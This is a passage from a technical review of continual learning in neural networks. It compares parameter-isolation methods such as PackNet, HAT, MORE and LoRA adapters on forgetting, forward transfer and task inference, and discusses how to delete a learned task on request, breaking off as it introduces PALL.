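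Researchers often tune a method on validation data from the whole sequence of tasks, which a real continual learner would not have. De Lange and colleagues allowed only data from the current task. For each new task, they fine-tuned a copy of the network with no protection for earlier tasks, to see what accuracy was possible. They then started the method at its most protective settings and gradually loosened them until it came within 20% of the copy's accuracy. If the copy reached 50%, for example, the method had to reach 40%.

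The table gives average accuracy after all ten tasks. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, since the network learned each task. A negative value means accuracy improved.

| | Family | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | Isolation | 49.13 | 0.00 |
| iCaRL | Replay | 47.27 | −1.11 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | Regularization | 46.90 | 1.58 |
| Gradient Episodic Memory | Replay | 45.13 | 4.96 |
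| HAT | Isolation | 43.57 | 0.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Regularization | 42.43 | 7.51 |
| Learning without Forgetting | Regularization | 41.91 | 3.08 |
| Ordinary sequential training | – | 21.30 | 26.90 |
| Training on all tasks together | – | 55.70 | – |

iCaRL keeps 4,500 old images and assigns a new image to the class with the most similar stored examples. Memory Aware Synapses works like elastic weight consolidation but measures a weight's importance by how strongly it affects the network's output.

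Both isolation methods forgot nothing, but PackNet ranked first and HAT sixth. PackNet usually scored lower than the other methods on a task it had just learned, because it could train only the free weights, but it overtook them as they forgot. Its lead is small. Elsewhere the paper reports 47.67% for PackNet in what appears to be the same experiment, which would put it 0.4 points ahead of iCaRL.

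Dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting, made PackNet's lead much clearer. With dropout, PackNet reached 54.28% on the standard network and 55.96% on a wider one, 6 points above the best result of any other method. Dropout lowered HAT's result on the standard network by more than 5 points, probably because randomly switching off units interfered with its gates.

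### Network size and task order

De Lange and colleagues repeated the test on three other networks and with two other task orders, which were based on how hard each task was to learn. All figures are final accuracies in percent, without dropout.

| | Small (0.6m parameters) | Standard (3.5m) | Wide (9.0m) | Deep (6.6m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet, random order | 46.68 | 49.13 | 47.64 | 35.54 |
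| PackNet, easy to hard | 49.21 | 50.57 | 47.37 | 34.56 |
| PackNet, hard to easy | 44.42 | 43.17 | 45.53 | 30.73 |
| HAT, random order | 44.19 | 43.57 | 43.78 | 8.06 |
| HAT, easy to hard | 43.89 | 43.93 | 41.63 | 28.64 |
| HAT, hard to easy | 33.52 | 40.21 | 41.76 | 27.21 |

PackNet's forgetting was 0.00 in all twelve runs. HAT's forgetting was usually close to zero but reached 3.21 points on the deep network, which is expected because its gates are nearly but not fully closed.

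A wide network with 15 times as many parameters as the small one gave PackNet little or no advantage. Extra depth hurt almost every method, including training on all tasks together, but in the random task order it reduced HAT's accuracy almost to chance. The first two tasks used over 80% of HAT's first convolutional layer, and almost none of it was left after the third. Later layers still had free capacity, but a new task could not learn its own low-level features to feed into them. PackNet avoids this imbalance because it frees the same share of every layer.

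De Lange and colleagues argue that HAT's original results depended on settings chosen with knowledge of the whole task sequence, so that the network filled up only at the end. Using data from only one task at a time, they could not find settings that did this reliably. Lowering the gate scale to free some units in a full layer caused catastrophic forgetting, probably because nearly binary gates release either all of the old units or none.

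They call the effect of task order insignificant overall, but this seems doubtful for PackNet, whose accuracy on the standard network was 7.4 points higher when tasks ran from easy to hard than from hard to easy. PackNet also lost its lead in the hard-to-easy order, scoring 43.17% to iCaRL's 43.29%.

PackNet got its worst result on all four networks when the hardest task came first, although Mallya and Lazebnik had advised that order. The tuning procedure may be part of the reason. If a hard first task allows little pruning, the procedure lowers the pruning rate and keeps it lower for later tasks, which uses up the free weights sooner.

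### Tasks with little in common

Isolation had its clearest advantage when the tasks differed most. De Lange and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on a sequence of eight datasets: flowers, indoor scenes, birds, cars, aircraft, human actions, letters and house numbers. PackNet reached 64.88% accuracy, and the next best method, Memory Aware Synapses, reached 45.72%. Learning without Forgetting reached 30.59% and forgot heavily when it was trained on the house numbers.

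On ten groups of species from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, PackNet led by 60.61% to 55.61%. In all three task orders, it even did slightly better on the molluscs than a network trained on all the groups together.

These two comparisons left out replay methods, which had no rule for dividing their memory among tasks of very different sizes. They also left out HAT, because it ran out of capacity. On the wildlife photographs, HAT's first task took up 85% of the network under a normal penalty for using free units. A penalty 36 times as strong reduced this to 21%, but accuracy on the task fell from 40.9% to 34.3%, and later tasks still soon filled the rest of the network.

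Some of PackNet's lead may also come from comparisons with weak versions of its rivals. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental* (2021) reports that Learning without Forgetting, with a suitable architecture and standard image augmentation, outperformed the latest task-incremental methods on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Other methods gained less from the same changes. Learning without Forgetting also beat PackNet over ten tasks in the 2026 radar tests by Rabie and colleagues, which is another reason not to treat the 2019 ranking as settled.

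### Forty tasks and then a different one

De Lange and colleagues looked for PackNet's limit by dividing Tiny ImageNet into 40 tasks of five classes each, then adding a 41st task, the house numbers of SVHN, which look nothing like the earlier photographs. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| | Average after 40 tasks | House numbers | Average after 41 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 67.52 | 26.62 | 66.52 |
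| iCaRL | 67.10 | 82.27 | 61.88 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 64.03 | 88.54 | 61.19 |
| HAT | 63.30 | 81.40 | 63.71 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 60.43 | 88.41 | 35.91 |

PackNet gave each task 27.1% of the weights that were still free. By the budget formula given earlier, 97% of the network was full after 11 tasks, and the twentieth task received only about 0.07% of the weights. PackNet still had the best average after 40 tasks. De Lange and colleagues suggest that the tasks were similar enough that later ones could use the frozen weights of earlier ones.

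The house numbers needed different features. PackNet had only about three weights in a million still free and could barely learn them. HAT learned them much better. Its first layer had filled up by the sixth task, but 18.8% of a later layer was still free. Memory Aware Synapses also learned them, but only with a looser penalty, which ruined its accuracy on the older tasks.

PackNet still has the highest average after 41 tasks, because the failed task counts for only 1/41 of it. An average over a long sequence can therefore hide the point at which an isolated network stops learning. A long sequence also worsens PackNet's problem with clean deletion, since the later tasks depended almost entirely on weights that belonged to earlier ones.

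### Three ways to ask the same question

All these scores depend on someone supplying the correct task label. Van de Ven and Tolias showed how much this matters by defining three scenarios, which differ in what information the network receives at test time and what it must output. Suppose the network has learned the digits in pairs (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, up to 8 and 9) and is now given an image of a 2.

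- In task-incremental learning, the network knows that the image comes from the second task and only has to choose between 2 and 3.
- In domain-incremental learning, it does not know the task but only has to say whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, which here means even or odd.
- In class-incremental learning, it does not know the task and has to choose among all ten digits.

They trained the same kind of network under each scenario. The table gives accuracy in percent.

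| | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 87.19 | 59.21 | 19.90 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 98.64 | 63.95 | 20.01 |
| Random subset of units per task | 99.10 | – | – |
| Replay of generated images | 99.61 | 96.83 | 91.79 |
| Training on all tasks together | 99.66 | 98.42 | 97.94 |

Every method scores well when it is given the task label, but only replay stays close to joint training without it. The isolation method has no score in the last two columns because it needs the label even in the domain-incremental case, where the answer does not have to identify the task.

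An obvious fix, running the input through every task's parameters and taking the most confident answer, can fail even if the network has forgotten nothing. In this invented example, mask A is for the task with digits 0 and 1, mask B is for the task with digits 2 and 3, and the image is again a 2.

| | First digit of the pair | Second digit of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| With mask A | "0": 0.90 | "1": 0.10 |
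| With mask B | "2": 0.80 | "3": 0.20 |

The network answers "0" because 0.90 is the highest probability. Mask B would have given the right answer, and no later training has changed its weights. The error comes from mask A, which was trained only on zeros and ones. Its two probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the image shows, so it can give one class a high probability even when the image belongs to neither.

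*A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* separates these two sources of error. For an input x:

P(class c of task k, given x) = P(class c, given x and task k) × P(task k, given x)

The first factor is predicting the class within a task, which isolation protects. The second is predicting the task itself. If a network picks the right task for 70% of inputs and then the right class for 95% of those, its accuracy is 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%, even if it has forgotten nothing. The paper proves that good performance on both factors is necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental learning.

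It also connects the second factor to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data. In the example, the network using mask A should have detected that the 2 was not one of its digits. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) extends the theory to inputs from tasks the network has never learned, and shows that task prediction and out-of-distribution detection bound each other, so a network cannot be very good at one and very bad at the other.

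### Teaching each task to reject the others

*A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay* (Kim, Ke and Liu, 2022) introduces MORE, a system built on this idea. MORE keeps HAT's protection but works without task labels. Its backbone is a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet and then frozen. Each transformer layer gets a small trainable module called an adapter, and HAT's gates control which adapter units each task uses.

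MORE gives each task its own head, with one extra output that means "none of these classes". It stores a few images from every task and uses them as examples of "none of these classes" when it trains on a new task. Replay methods would instead use the stored images to rehearse the old tasks.

In the example above, mask A might now give 0.10 to "0", 0.02 to "1" and 0.88 to "none of these". If mask B gives 0.75 to "2", 0.15 to "3" and 0.10 to "none of these", the highest probability for an actual digit is 0.75, so the network answers "2".

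At test time, MORE runs the image through all the task models and drops their "none of these" outputs. It then multiplies each task's probabilities by a coefficient that is larger when the image's features are close to those of a class in that task, and predicts the class with the highest product. The computation needed to classify an image therefore grows with the number of tasks.

Kim and colleagues compared MORE with plain HAT, which had to infer the task from the entropy of its outputs, and with several replay methods. The table includes the two strongest replay methods: DER++, which stores old images, and PASS, which generates data instead. All methods used the same pretrained backbone. The figures are final accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs.

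| | HAT, task guessed | DER++ | PASS | MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 83.30 | 84.63 | 86.21 | 89.16 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 62.34 | 69.73 | 68.90 | 70.23 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 56.72 | 70.03 | 66.77 | 70.53 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5 tasks | 57.91 | 55.84 | 61.03 | 64.97 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | 53.12 | 54.20 | 58.34 | 63.06 |
| Average | 62.68 | 66.89 | 68.25 | 71.59 |

Splitting the same images into more tasks made HAT worse, because it had more wrong masks to choose from. Kim and colleagues also tried a simple classifier that needs no further training. It takes features from the pretrained backbone and assigns each image to the class with the nearest average features. It scored 85.80% on CIFAR-10, 58.94% on CIFAR-100 and 54.75% on Tiny ImageNet, beating HAT in three of the five rows. In those cases, errors in choosing the task cancelled out everything HAT had gained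 by training.

In every row, MORE beat both replay methods and the simple classifier, the latter by between 3 and 12 points. Its lead over DER++ on CIFAR-100, however, is smaller than the variation between runs. SupSup's entropy method, which had worked very well on shuffled digits, reached only 33.1% on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, although it used a different network and no pretraining.

### What limits task inference

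The main weakness was overconfidence in early tasks. The first task has no stored images to learn from, and the next few have only a narrow selection, so their heads get less training in rejecting images from other tasks. On CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks, 73% of MORE's errors were images assigned to a task earlier than the true one.

Kim and colleagues corrected this by retraining the old heads after each new task, using images from later tasks as extra examples of "none of these". They kept the layers below fixed. Errors were then split about equally between earlier and later tasks, and accuracy rose from 66.19% to 70.53%.

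MORE needs stored images, but not many. When Kim and colleagues halved the store, MORE's average accuracy fell by only 0.15 points, while DER++ lost almost 5 points. Pretraining mattered much more. With a backbone pretrained on 200 ImageNet classes instead of 611, MORE's average dropped to 57.80%, only about a point ahead of PASS, and several replay methods beat it on CIFAR-10.

Kim and colleagues also found that the systems were imperfect at telling images of classes they had learned from images of classes still to come. They measured the chance that a random image of a learned class gets a higher score than a random image of an unlearned one, so guessing would give 50%. MORE averaged 75.0% and HAT 73.6%, so training with "none of these" examples helped only slightly.

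*Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* argues that an ordinary out-of-distribution detector is the wrong tool for predicting which task an input belongs to, because it checks only whether the input looks unusual for one task. A continual learner also has information about the other tasks from its stored images and the tasks it has learned, so it can compare how likely the input is under each task.

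That comparison improves selection but weakens isolation. MORE's gates protect what each task has learned, but each new task's adapter units and head are trained partly on images from earlier tasks, and the old heads are retrained using images from later ones. Deleting a task's own units and head would therefore leave traces of its data in the rest of the network, and its stored images would also need to be deleted.

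These experiments support the claim that isolation protects earlier tasks when the task label is correct. They also show that a protected network can still run out of capacity or use the wrong parameters. None of them removed a task and measured what remained.

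## What isolation costs in forward transfer

A network that forgets nothing can still learn the next task badly, as PackNet did with the house numbers. Isolation can hold learning back in three ways. The frozen features of old tasks may not suit a new task that has to use them. Earlier tasks may leave few weights to train for later ones. And once a task's parameters are frozen, nothing the network learns later can improve its performance on that task.

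Of the three problems, only the inability to improve old tasks is inherent to freezing. Adding capacity eases the shortage of free weights, and letting each task choose among old features can keep out the unsuitable ones. Task order affects all three problems because it determines which features the network freezes first and which tasks come late.

### Ten robot tasks, learned twice

Wołczyk and colleagues built Continual World because they thought the field focused too much on forgetting and too little on transfer. A simulated robot arm learns ten tasks, such as using a hammer, closing a tap and unplugging a peg, with a million training steps for each. It then repeats the ten, making twenty tasks, each with its own output head.

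To find out how much transfer was possible, they trained a network on one task and fine-tuned it on another, for every pair of tasks. For each task in the sequence, they then took the transfer from the most helpful earlier task, and averaged these values to get a reference of 0.46. A learner that remembered everything useful should reach at least this value, and could exceed it by combining several old skills.

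The table gives success rates averaged over the twenty tasks. The first column is the sum of the next two. Forward transfer uses the learning-curve formula from the opening section.

| | Success just after training | Success at the end | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
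| Memory Aware Synapses | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| Replay as a limit on updates (A-GEM) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Replay of all past data | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

A value below −1 means the robot hardly learned. For example, if training from scratch averaged 0.60, a transfer of −1.34 would mean an average of 0.06.

PackNet avoided forgetting and learned new tasks as well as fine-tuning did. Their forward transfer over the whole sequence differed by 0.01, which is well within the uncertainty. The penalty methods also forgot almost nothing, but they learned new tasks more slowly than a fresh network. A penalty discourages changes to weights that the new task may need, while PackNet trains its free weights without that restriction.

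The averages combine two passes with different results. On the first ten tasks, transfer was 0.32 for fine-tuning and 0.21 for PackNet, so isolation may have reduced transfer there. When the same tasks were repeated, transfer was 0.08 for fine-tuning and 0.17 for PackNet. Fine-tuning did worse the second time even though all its weights were free, so a late decline does not always mean that isolation has used up the network's capacity. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that long training may make a network less able to learn, or that the learner explores new tasks poorly. They also think PackNet used its capacity inefficiently, since its performance dropped at the start of the second pass, when it needed no new capacity for tasks it had already learned.

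Both methods stayed far below 0.46. A smaller experiment by Wołczyk and colleagues suggests one reason. They trained networks on three tasks, A, B and C, where learning A helps with C but learning B helps less or does harm. Putting B in the middle reduced the benefit from A, even for PackNet. Forgetting can't explain PackNet's loss, because it still had all of A's weights. They suspect that switching on B's weights was enough to make C harder to learn. PackNet forces every task to use all the old weights, a rule that Hung and colleagues had found hurt performance on images.

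### Where the transfer came from

The robot's learning algorithm trains an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward they will bring. Only the actor is needed after training, so Wołczyk and colleagues recommend protecting the actor and letting the critic change freely.

*Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* measured how much each part contributes to transfer, using all 100 ordered pairs of the ten tasks. Carrying over only the old critic gave an average transfer of 0.20, while carrying over only the old actor gave 0.06. Using the old policy to collect the first 10,000 steps of experience gave 0.09, and all three together gave 0.35. Much of PackNet's transfer may therefore have come through the critic, which PackNet did not isolate.

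Freezing the critic's hidden layers and training only its output layer reduced transfer to −1.29 and made it negative for every pair. This is a more extreme case of the problem with frozen features than PackNet, which has some trainable weights in every layer. Features that help as a starting point can therefore do serious harm if they cannot change.

The paper then combined two improvements in a method called ClonEx-SAC. The learner stores some old data and trains its shared actor to keep imitating its earlier decisions. At the start of each task, it tries all its old policies and explores with the one that gets the most reward. The next table compares this method with PackNet and elastic weight consolidation, both using the same exploration rule, over all twenty tasks.

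| | Success at the end | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| ClonEx-SAC | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| PackNet, same exploration | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, same exploration | 0.71 | 0.28 |

With better exploration, the reference for transfer rises to 0.55, and ClonEx-SAC almost matched it. A learner can therefore keep its old skills and still transfer much more than PackNet does. The gap of 0.31 is a rough estimate of how much transfer PackNet lost, but some of it may come from PackNet's fixed capacity, and ClonEx-SAC, unlike PackNet, needs stored data. Better exploration also turned elastic weight consolidation's negative transfer positive, so retaining old skills does not fully explain its poor result in the original benchmark.

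The absolute scores should be treated with some caution. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) points out that the original benchmark's robot environments had faulty reward functions, which a later version corrected.

Isolation looked weaker in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which ran the sequence of ten tasks once. Forward transfer was −0.03 for progressive networks, −0.09 for PackNet and −0.13 for the composed policies of Malagón and colleagues, though none of the three forgot anything. Fine-tuning also had negative transfer, at −0.12, and the paper's own method reached only about zero.

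All the methods learned poorly in this experiment. PackNet succeeded in 29% of attempts, compared with 84% on the same sequence in the 2022 study, so the training conditions must have differed considerably. The isolation methods also had only three runs each, while the other methods had ten. The results are better evidence that positive transfer depends on the setup than that isolation prevents it.

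### Related and unrelated old tasks

Most pairs of tasks in Continual World help each other or have little effect, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether a learner can ignore irrelevant knowledge. *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors* (Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato, 2020) introduced CTrL, a set of image-classification sequences that tests reuse and interference separately. In four short sequences, the last task is a variation on the first, with unrelated tasks in between. In a fifth, the tasks are all unrelated.

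They also proposed a modular method that uses a stack of seven modules. For each new task, the method finds the old task whose features best classify the new images, then tries keeping different numbers of that task's lower modules and adding new ones above them. It trains each candidate and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Old modules stay frozen, but the new task does not have to use them.

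Transfer in the next table is accuracy on the last task minus the accuracy of a network trained on that task alone. Unlike the measure in Continual World, it doesn't account for how quickly the network learned. A value of 0.1 is ten percentage points.

| Last task | Elastic weight consolidation | Progressive networks | HAT | Wide HAT | Modular method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task with much less data | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
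| First task with much more data | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| First task with changed images | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| First task with shuffled labels | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated task | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Progressive networks did worse than a fresh network on the unrelated task, even though they add a full column for every task and so cannot have run out of capacity. Veniat and colleagues attribute this to interference, because every new module takes input from all the old ones. The modular method also froze its old modules but avoided the loss by leaving them out, so the harm came from the forced connections rather than from freezing.

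HAT's losses seem to have a different cause, at least in part. A version with about six times the memory halved the loss on the unrelated task, which suggests that HAT was short of capacity. But the published figures are rounded to one decimal place, so a difference of 0.1 is only approximate. HAT also ran on a different type of network from the others, and Veniat and colleagues tuned HAT and elastic weight consolidation on whole sequences, which gave both methods an advantage.

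When the images changed, the best approach was to replace the lowest module and keep those above it, but the modular method does not allow old modules on top of new ones. It gained nothing, while elastic weight consolidation gained 0.3. The modular method also depends on finding the right old task to reuse modules from. When Veniat and colleagues picked one at random, the method stopped sharing modules, and transfer fell by 0.2 on the task with less data and by 0.3 on the task with shuffled labels.

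Across the short sequences, average accuracy was 64% for the modular method, 58% for separate networks and 57% for progressive networks. Progressive networks used more than three times as much memory as separate networks and were no more accurate, even though they transferred well when a related task came back with little data.

The advantage of selective reuse was larger on a sequence of 100 tasks, where the modular method was 18 percentage points more accurate than separate networks and used less than half their memory. Later tasks in this sequence tended to have less data, which makes knowledge from earlier tasks more useful. *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (2021) also found that modular methods tended to beat replay, HAT and elastic weight consolidation on CTrL.

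On two common test sequences, shuffled MNIST digits and CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the modular method shared no modules between tasks and became a set of separate networks. Each task was distinct and had plenty of data, so reusing modules offered little benefit. High scores on such sequences are therefore weak evidence that an isolation method transfers knowledge well.

### Whether remembering more helps with new tasks

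Wołczyk and colleagues concluded that many methods sacrifice forward transfer to prevent forgetting. In *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue that this conclusion depends on how transfer is measured. A method that restrains training to protect old tasks may learn a new task slowly even when the knowledge it retains is useful. The usual measures combine the effect of that restraint with the usefulness of the retained knowledge.

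They separate them by testing a copy of the network before it trains on the next task. They freeze the copy's features and train a temporary linear classifier on a few examples of each new class:

Forward transfer = the average, over all tasks after the first, of the temporary classifier's test accuracy

The classifier is then discarded, and ordinary training continues. On this measure, transfer was generally better for methods that forgot less. The table gives the rank correlation between retention and transfer for networks that started from random weights. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree exactly. The ranges cover different numbers of examples per class.

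| Sequence | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| ImageNet, 100 tasks | 0.79 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 0.56 to 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks with one class from each of 20 themes | 0.3 to 0.4 |

In the last row, for pretrained networks with five examples per class, the correlation was only 0.16, which could easily be chance.

The amount of data in the new task also matters. On ImageNet, plain fine-tuning lost an average of 55 percentage points on old tasks, while a meta-learning method that kept training on old data lost 11. Yet their accuracy on each task just after full training on it was almost the same, at 72.2% and 71.9%. The network that remembered more had better features to start from, but this advantage disappeared once it had trained on all the new data.

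The evidence does not show that retention itself caused the better features. The two methods that generally forgot least had access to all the old data while learning new tasks, whereas fine-tuning had access to none of it. Training on more varied data could improve both retention and features. Chen and colleagues found that networks that forgot less tended to have more varied and separable features, but that fits either explanation.

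The study also didn't test any isolation methods. An isolated network keeps its old features exactly as they were, so those features don't get the further training on mixed data that may have improved them in this study. Perfect retention therefore doesn't guarantee the same benefit.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Chen and colleagues accept that protection and transfer must conflict when a network is too small for all its tasks. They also accept that remembering would hurt if the tasks worked against each other, though they think this is rare. Wołczyk and colleagues say better memory should help a learner use past experience on new tasks. ClonEx-SAC supports both points, since it transferred far more than methods that protected old skills by restricting the weights.

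### Adapters for language models

Recent work on language models often uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and adds a pair of small trainable matrices alongside some of them. Giving each task its own set of these matrices, called an adapter, is a form of parameter isolation. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) calls even a single adapter "a mild form of parameter isolation".

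The paper cites earlier findings that methods of this kind learn less and forget less than full fine-tuning. The limited number of trainable weights is probably not the whole explanation, because the paper also cites evidence that increasing adapter size beyond a small size brings little improvement.

*Latent-LoRA* (2026) combines compact adapters with a rule for choosing among them. The table compares its results with those of two earlier LoRA methods for continual learning, using Llama-2-13B on one ordering of a set of language tasks.

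| | Final average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | 44.17 | 10.52 |
| GainLoRA | 54.93 | 1.98 |
| Latent-LoRA | 56.21 | 0.01 |

With the forgetting added back, O-LoRA scores roughly 55 just after training, GainLoRA 57 and Latent-LoRA 56. Most of Latent-LoRA's lead over O-LoRA therefore comes from forgetting less, and its near-perfect retention does not seem to have hurt its learning of new tasks much. These scores do not show whether old tasks helped new ones, which would require comparing them with the scores of adapters trained on each task alone.

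Separate adapters also bring back the problem of growth. *Mixtures of SubExperts for Large Language Continual Learning* (2025) warns that they become a storage burden as tasks accumulate, and that reusing them across tasks can cause interference. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) instead builds adapters from one shared set of components and updates that set as tasks arrive. It reports memory savings of up to 281 times and says one set can replace hundreds of adapters. Sharing components saves memory but gives up separation, since a new task can change components that old tasks use.

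### Old tasks that cannot improve

Veniat and colleagues acknowledge that freezing modules protects old tasks from damage but also prevents later learning from improving them. Extra capacity does not prevent this loss, but task order determines how large it is. In the CTrL sequence where the first task returns with much more data, new modules can learn it well, but the original version keeps the accuracy it got from the small dataset. If the large dataset comes first, the modules trained on it can be reused for the small one, and the modular method gained 0.4 in that case.

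Isolation prevents later training from improving performance on earlier tasks, but other methods, which allow this, have not gained much from it. Wołczyk and colleagues saw no substantial improvement on earlier tasks with any method, although every task in their sequence appeared twice.

Meinert and colleagues think a continual learner should correct old knowledge when conditions change, keep learning late in its life, and stay within fixed limits on storage and computation, all without task labels. They call this an integration problem because researchers often study these abilities separately, and separate tests do not show that one agent can have them all. A method can also do well on one limit and badly on another. For example, Malagón and colleagues' network grows only linearly in size, but the computation needed to run it can grow quadratically because each policy depends on earlier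 ones.

Their paper reviews existing work and proposes a benchmark, so it does not measure how much isolation reduces transfer. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent meets all their requirements. One requirement is that a learner should choose what to release when space runs short. Selective reuse makes that harder, because several newer tasks may depend on the same old module.

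## 2021 to 2026: deleting a task on request

A network learns later tasks faster when they reuse an earlier task's features, but the earlier task then becomes harder to remove. Suppose a network has learned tasks A, B and C in that order, each with its own output layer, and the operator has to delete one task. The table shows the effect on the other two under four methods. The PackNet row uses the 25-weight filter from earlier, in which 10 weights were trained on A, 10 on B and 5 on C. In the HAT row, A uses units 1 to 4 of every layer, B uses units 3 to 6 and C uses units 5 to 8.

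| | Deleting C | Deleting A |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive networks | A and B work as before | B loses one of two inputs at each layer above the first, and C loses one of three |
| PackNet | A and B work as before | B loses 10 of its 20 weights, and C loses 10 of its 25 |
| HAT | A and B work as before | B loses the weights between units 3 and 4 of neighbouring layers; C works as before |
| Piggyback | A and B work as before | B and C work as before |

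Under every method, deleting the last task leaves the others intact because none of them reuse its features. Deleting an early task damages the later tasks that do, which means every later task in PackNet and progressive networks, but only those that share units with the deleted task in HAT.

To delete C from HAT, the operator has to reset every weight that was still free when training on C began, because that training can change any of them, including those C does not end up using. This reset cannot harm A or B. But if HAT protected some of A's or B's weights only partly, C's data also shifted those weights slightly, and resetting the free weights will not undo that.

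PackNet has a similar problem with its first task, A. All tasks share the biases and batch-normalisation values that the network learned on A, so these still reflect A after A's weights are deleted. Resetting them would change how the network performs B and C.

Piggyback avoids these problems because each mask starts from the same scores over the same frozen backbone. B's mask would have been the same if A had never existed, so erasing A's mask and output layer removes everything the network learned from A's data. But the backbone keeps whatever it could already do, which for the bird task was most of the ability. Someone with a few bird photographs could therefore restore most of that ability by training a new output layer.

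### What A leaves behind in B

In the other three methods, deleting A's weights does not remove A's influence on B, because training fitted B's weights to work with A's frozen features. In the one-weight model, for example, B's weight ended at 1 only because A's was 2.

Task A can also affect which weights task B uses. PackNet gives B only the positions that A left free, so B's positions show where A's weights were not. HAT and Winning SubNetworks also let B choose which of A's features to reuse, and that choice depends on what A learned. B's training may also start from values that A left in the free weights, unless those weights are reset first.

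The influence can pass through B to tasks that share nothing with A. In the HAT example, C uses none of A's units, but it uses units 5 and 6, whose weights B trained alongside A's features. Removing every trace of A would mean retraining B and C, but a continual learner normally no longer has their data.

Researchers have tried preventing later tasks from building on anything that might have to be deleted, and they have also tried allowing this and repairing the damage after a deletion.

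### Separate models for temporary tasks

Liu and colleagues took the preventive approach. They give the example of a patient who asks a service robot to help with a medical treatment and later wants no sign of it when a friend visits. In their setting, each request is to learn a task permanently, learn it temporarily or forget it.

A main model learns the permanent tasks with DER++, a replay method that stores old images together with the network's outputs for them. For each temporary task, the program makes a complete copy of the main model and trains the copy on that task's data. If the user asks to forget the task, the program deletes the copy and the task's stored examples. If the user decides to keep the task, the program trains the main model to reproduce the copy's outputs on the stored examples and then deletes the copy.

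Temporary tasks can therefore benefit from permanent ones without leaving anything in them. This allows both reuse and deletion, but users must decide in advance which tasks they will never want to delete. The published pseudocode would leak temporary data into the main model, because it replays stored examples from all current tasks, including temporary ones, while that model trains. This is probably a mistake, since the accompanying text on merging mentions replaying only tasks that the model is to remember fully.

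To test whether deletion left a trace, Liu and colleagues trained five networks that learned and then deleted certain tasks, and five that never saw those tasks. They compared the networks' outputs on the deleted tasks' test images using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If deletion worked, the two groups should differ no more than the networks that never saw the tasks differ among themselves. The last column gives the share of distances between the groups that fell within that range. The results are for CIFAR-100 split into five tasks.

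| | Accuracy on remaining tasks (%) | Distance among networks that never saw the task | Distance between the groups | Within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 63.86 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 96% |
| Temporary copies | 63.90 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 96% |
| Temporary models from random weights | 61.51 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 96% |
| DER++ | 66.66 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Learning with Selective Forgetting | 37.92 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0% |

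Starting temporary models as copies of the main model raised accuracy by 2.4 points compared with starting them from random weights. DER++ was even more accurate, partly because merging a copy into the main model loses some of what the copy had learned.

The last two rows show why low accuracy does not prove deletion. To delete a task from DER++, Liu and colleagues trained the network to give every answer the same probability on the task's stored images. Learning with Selective Forgetting, a method from 2021, trains the network to answer wrongly on the deleted task. Both methods aim for poor performance, but their outputs clearly differed from those of networks that had never seen the task, so an observer could tell that something had been removed.

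The distance test can also miss a failed deletion. On CIFAR-10, elastic weight consolidation had 76% of its distances within range, although Liu and colleagues describe no deletion procedure for it. Networks trained with it varied so much from run to run that a remaining trace of the task could be hard to detect with five networks in each group.

The main drawback is memory use, because each temporary task needs a full model. If users may ask to delete any task, every task is temporary and the method becomes a collection of separate networks. Ten ResNet-34-type networks take up 813 MB, compared with 81 MB for one.

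### PALL repairs the damage afterwards

Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning*, wanted to be able to delete any task without storing a separate network for each. Their method, PALL, keeps all tasks in one network of fixed size and lets later tasks reuse earlier weights. It learns a task in four steps:

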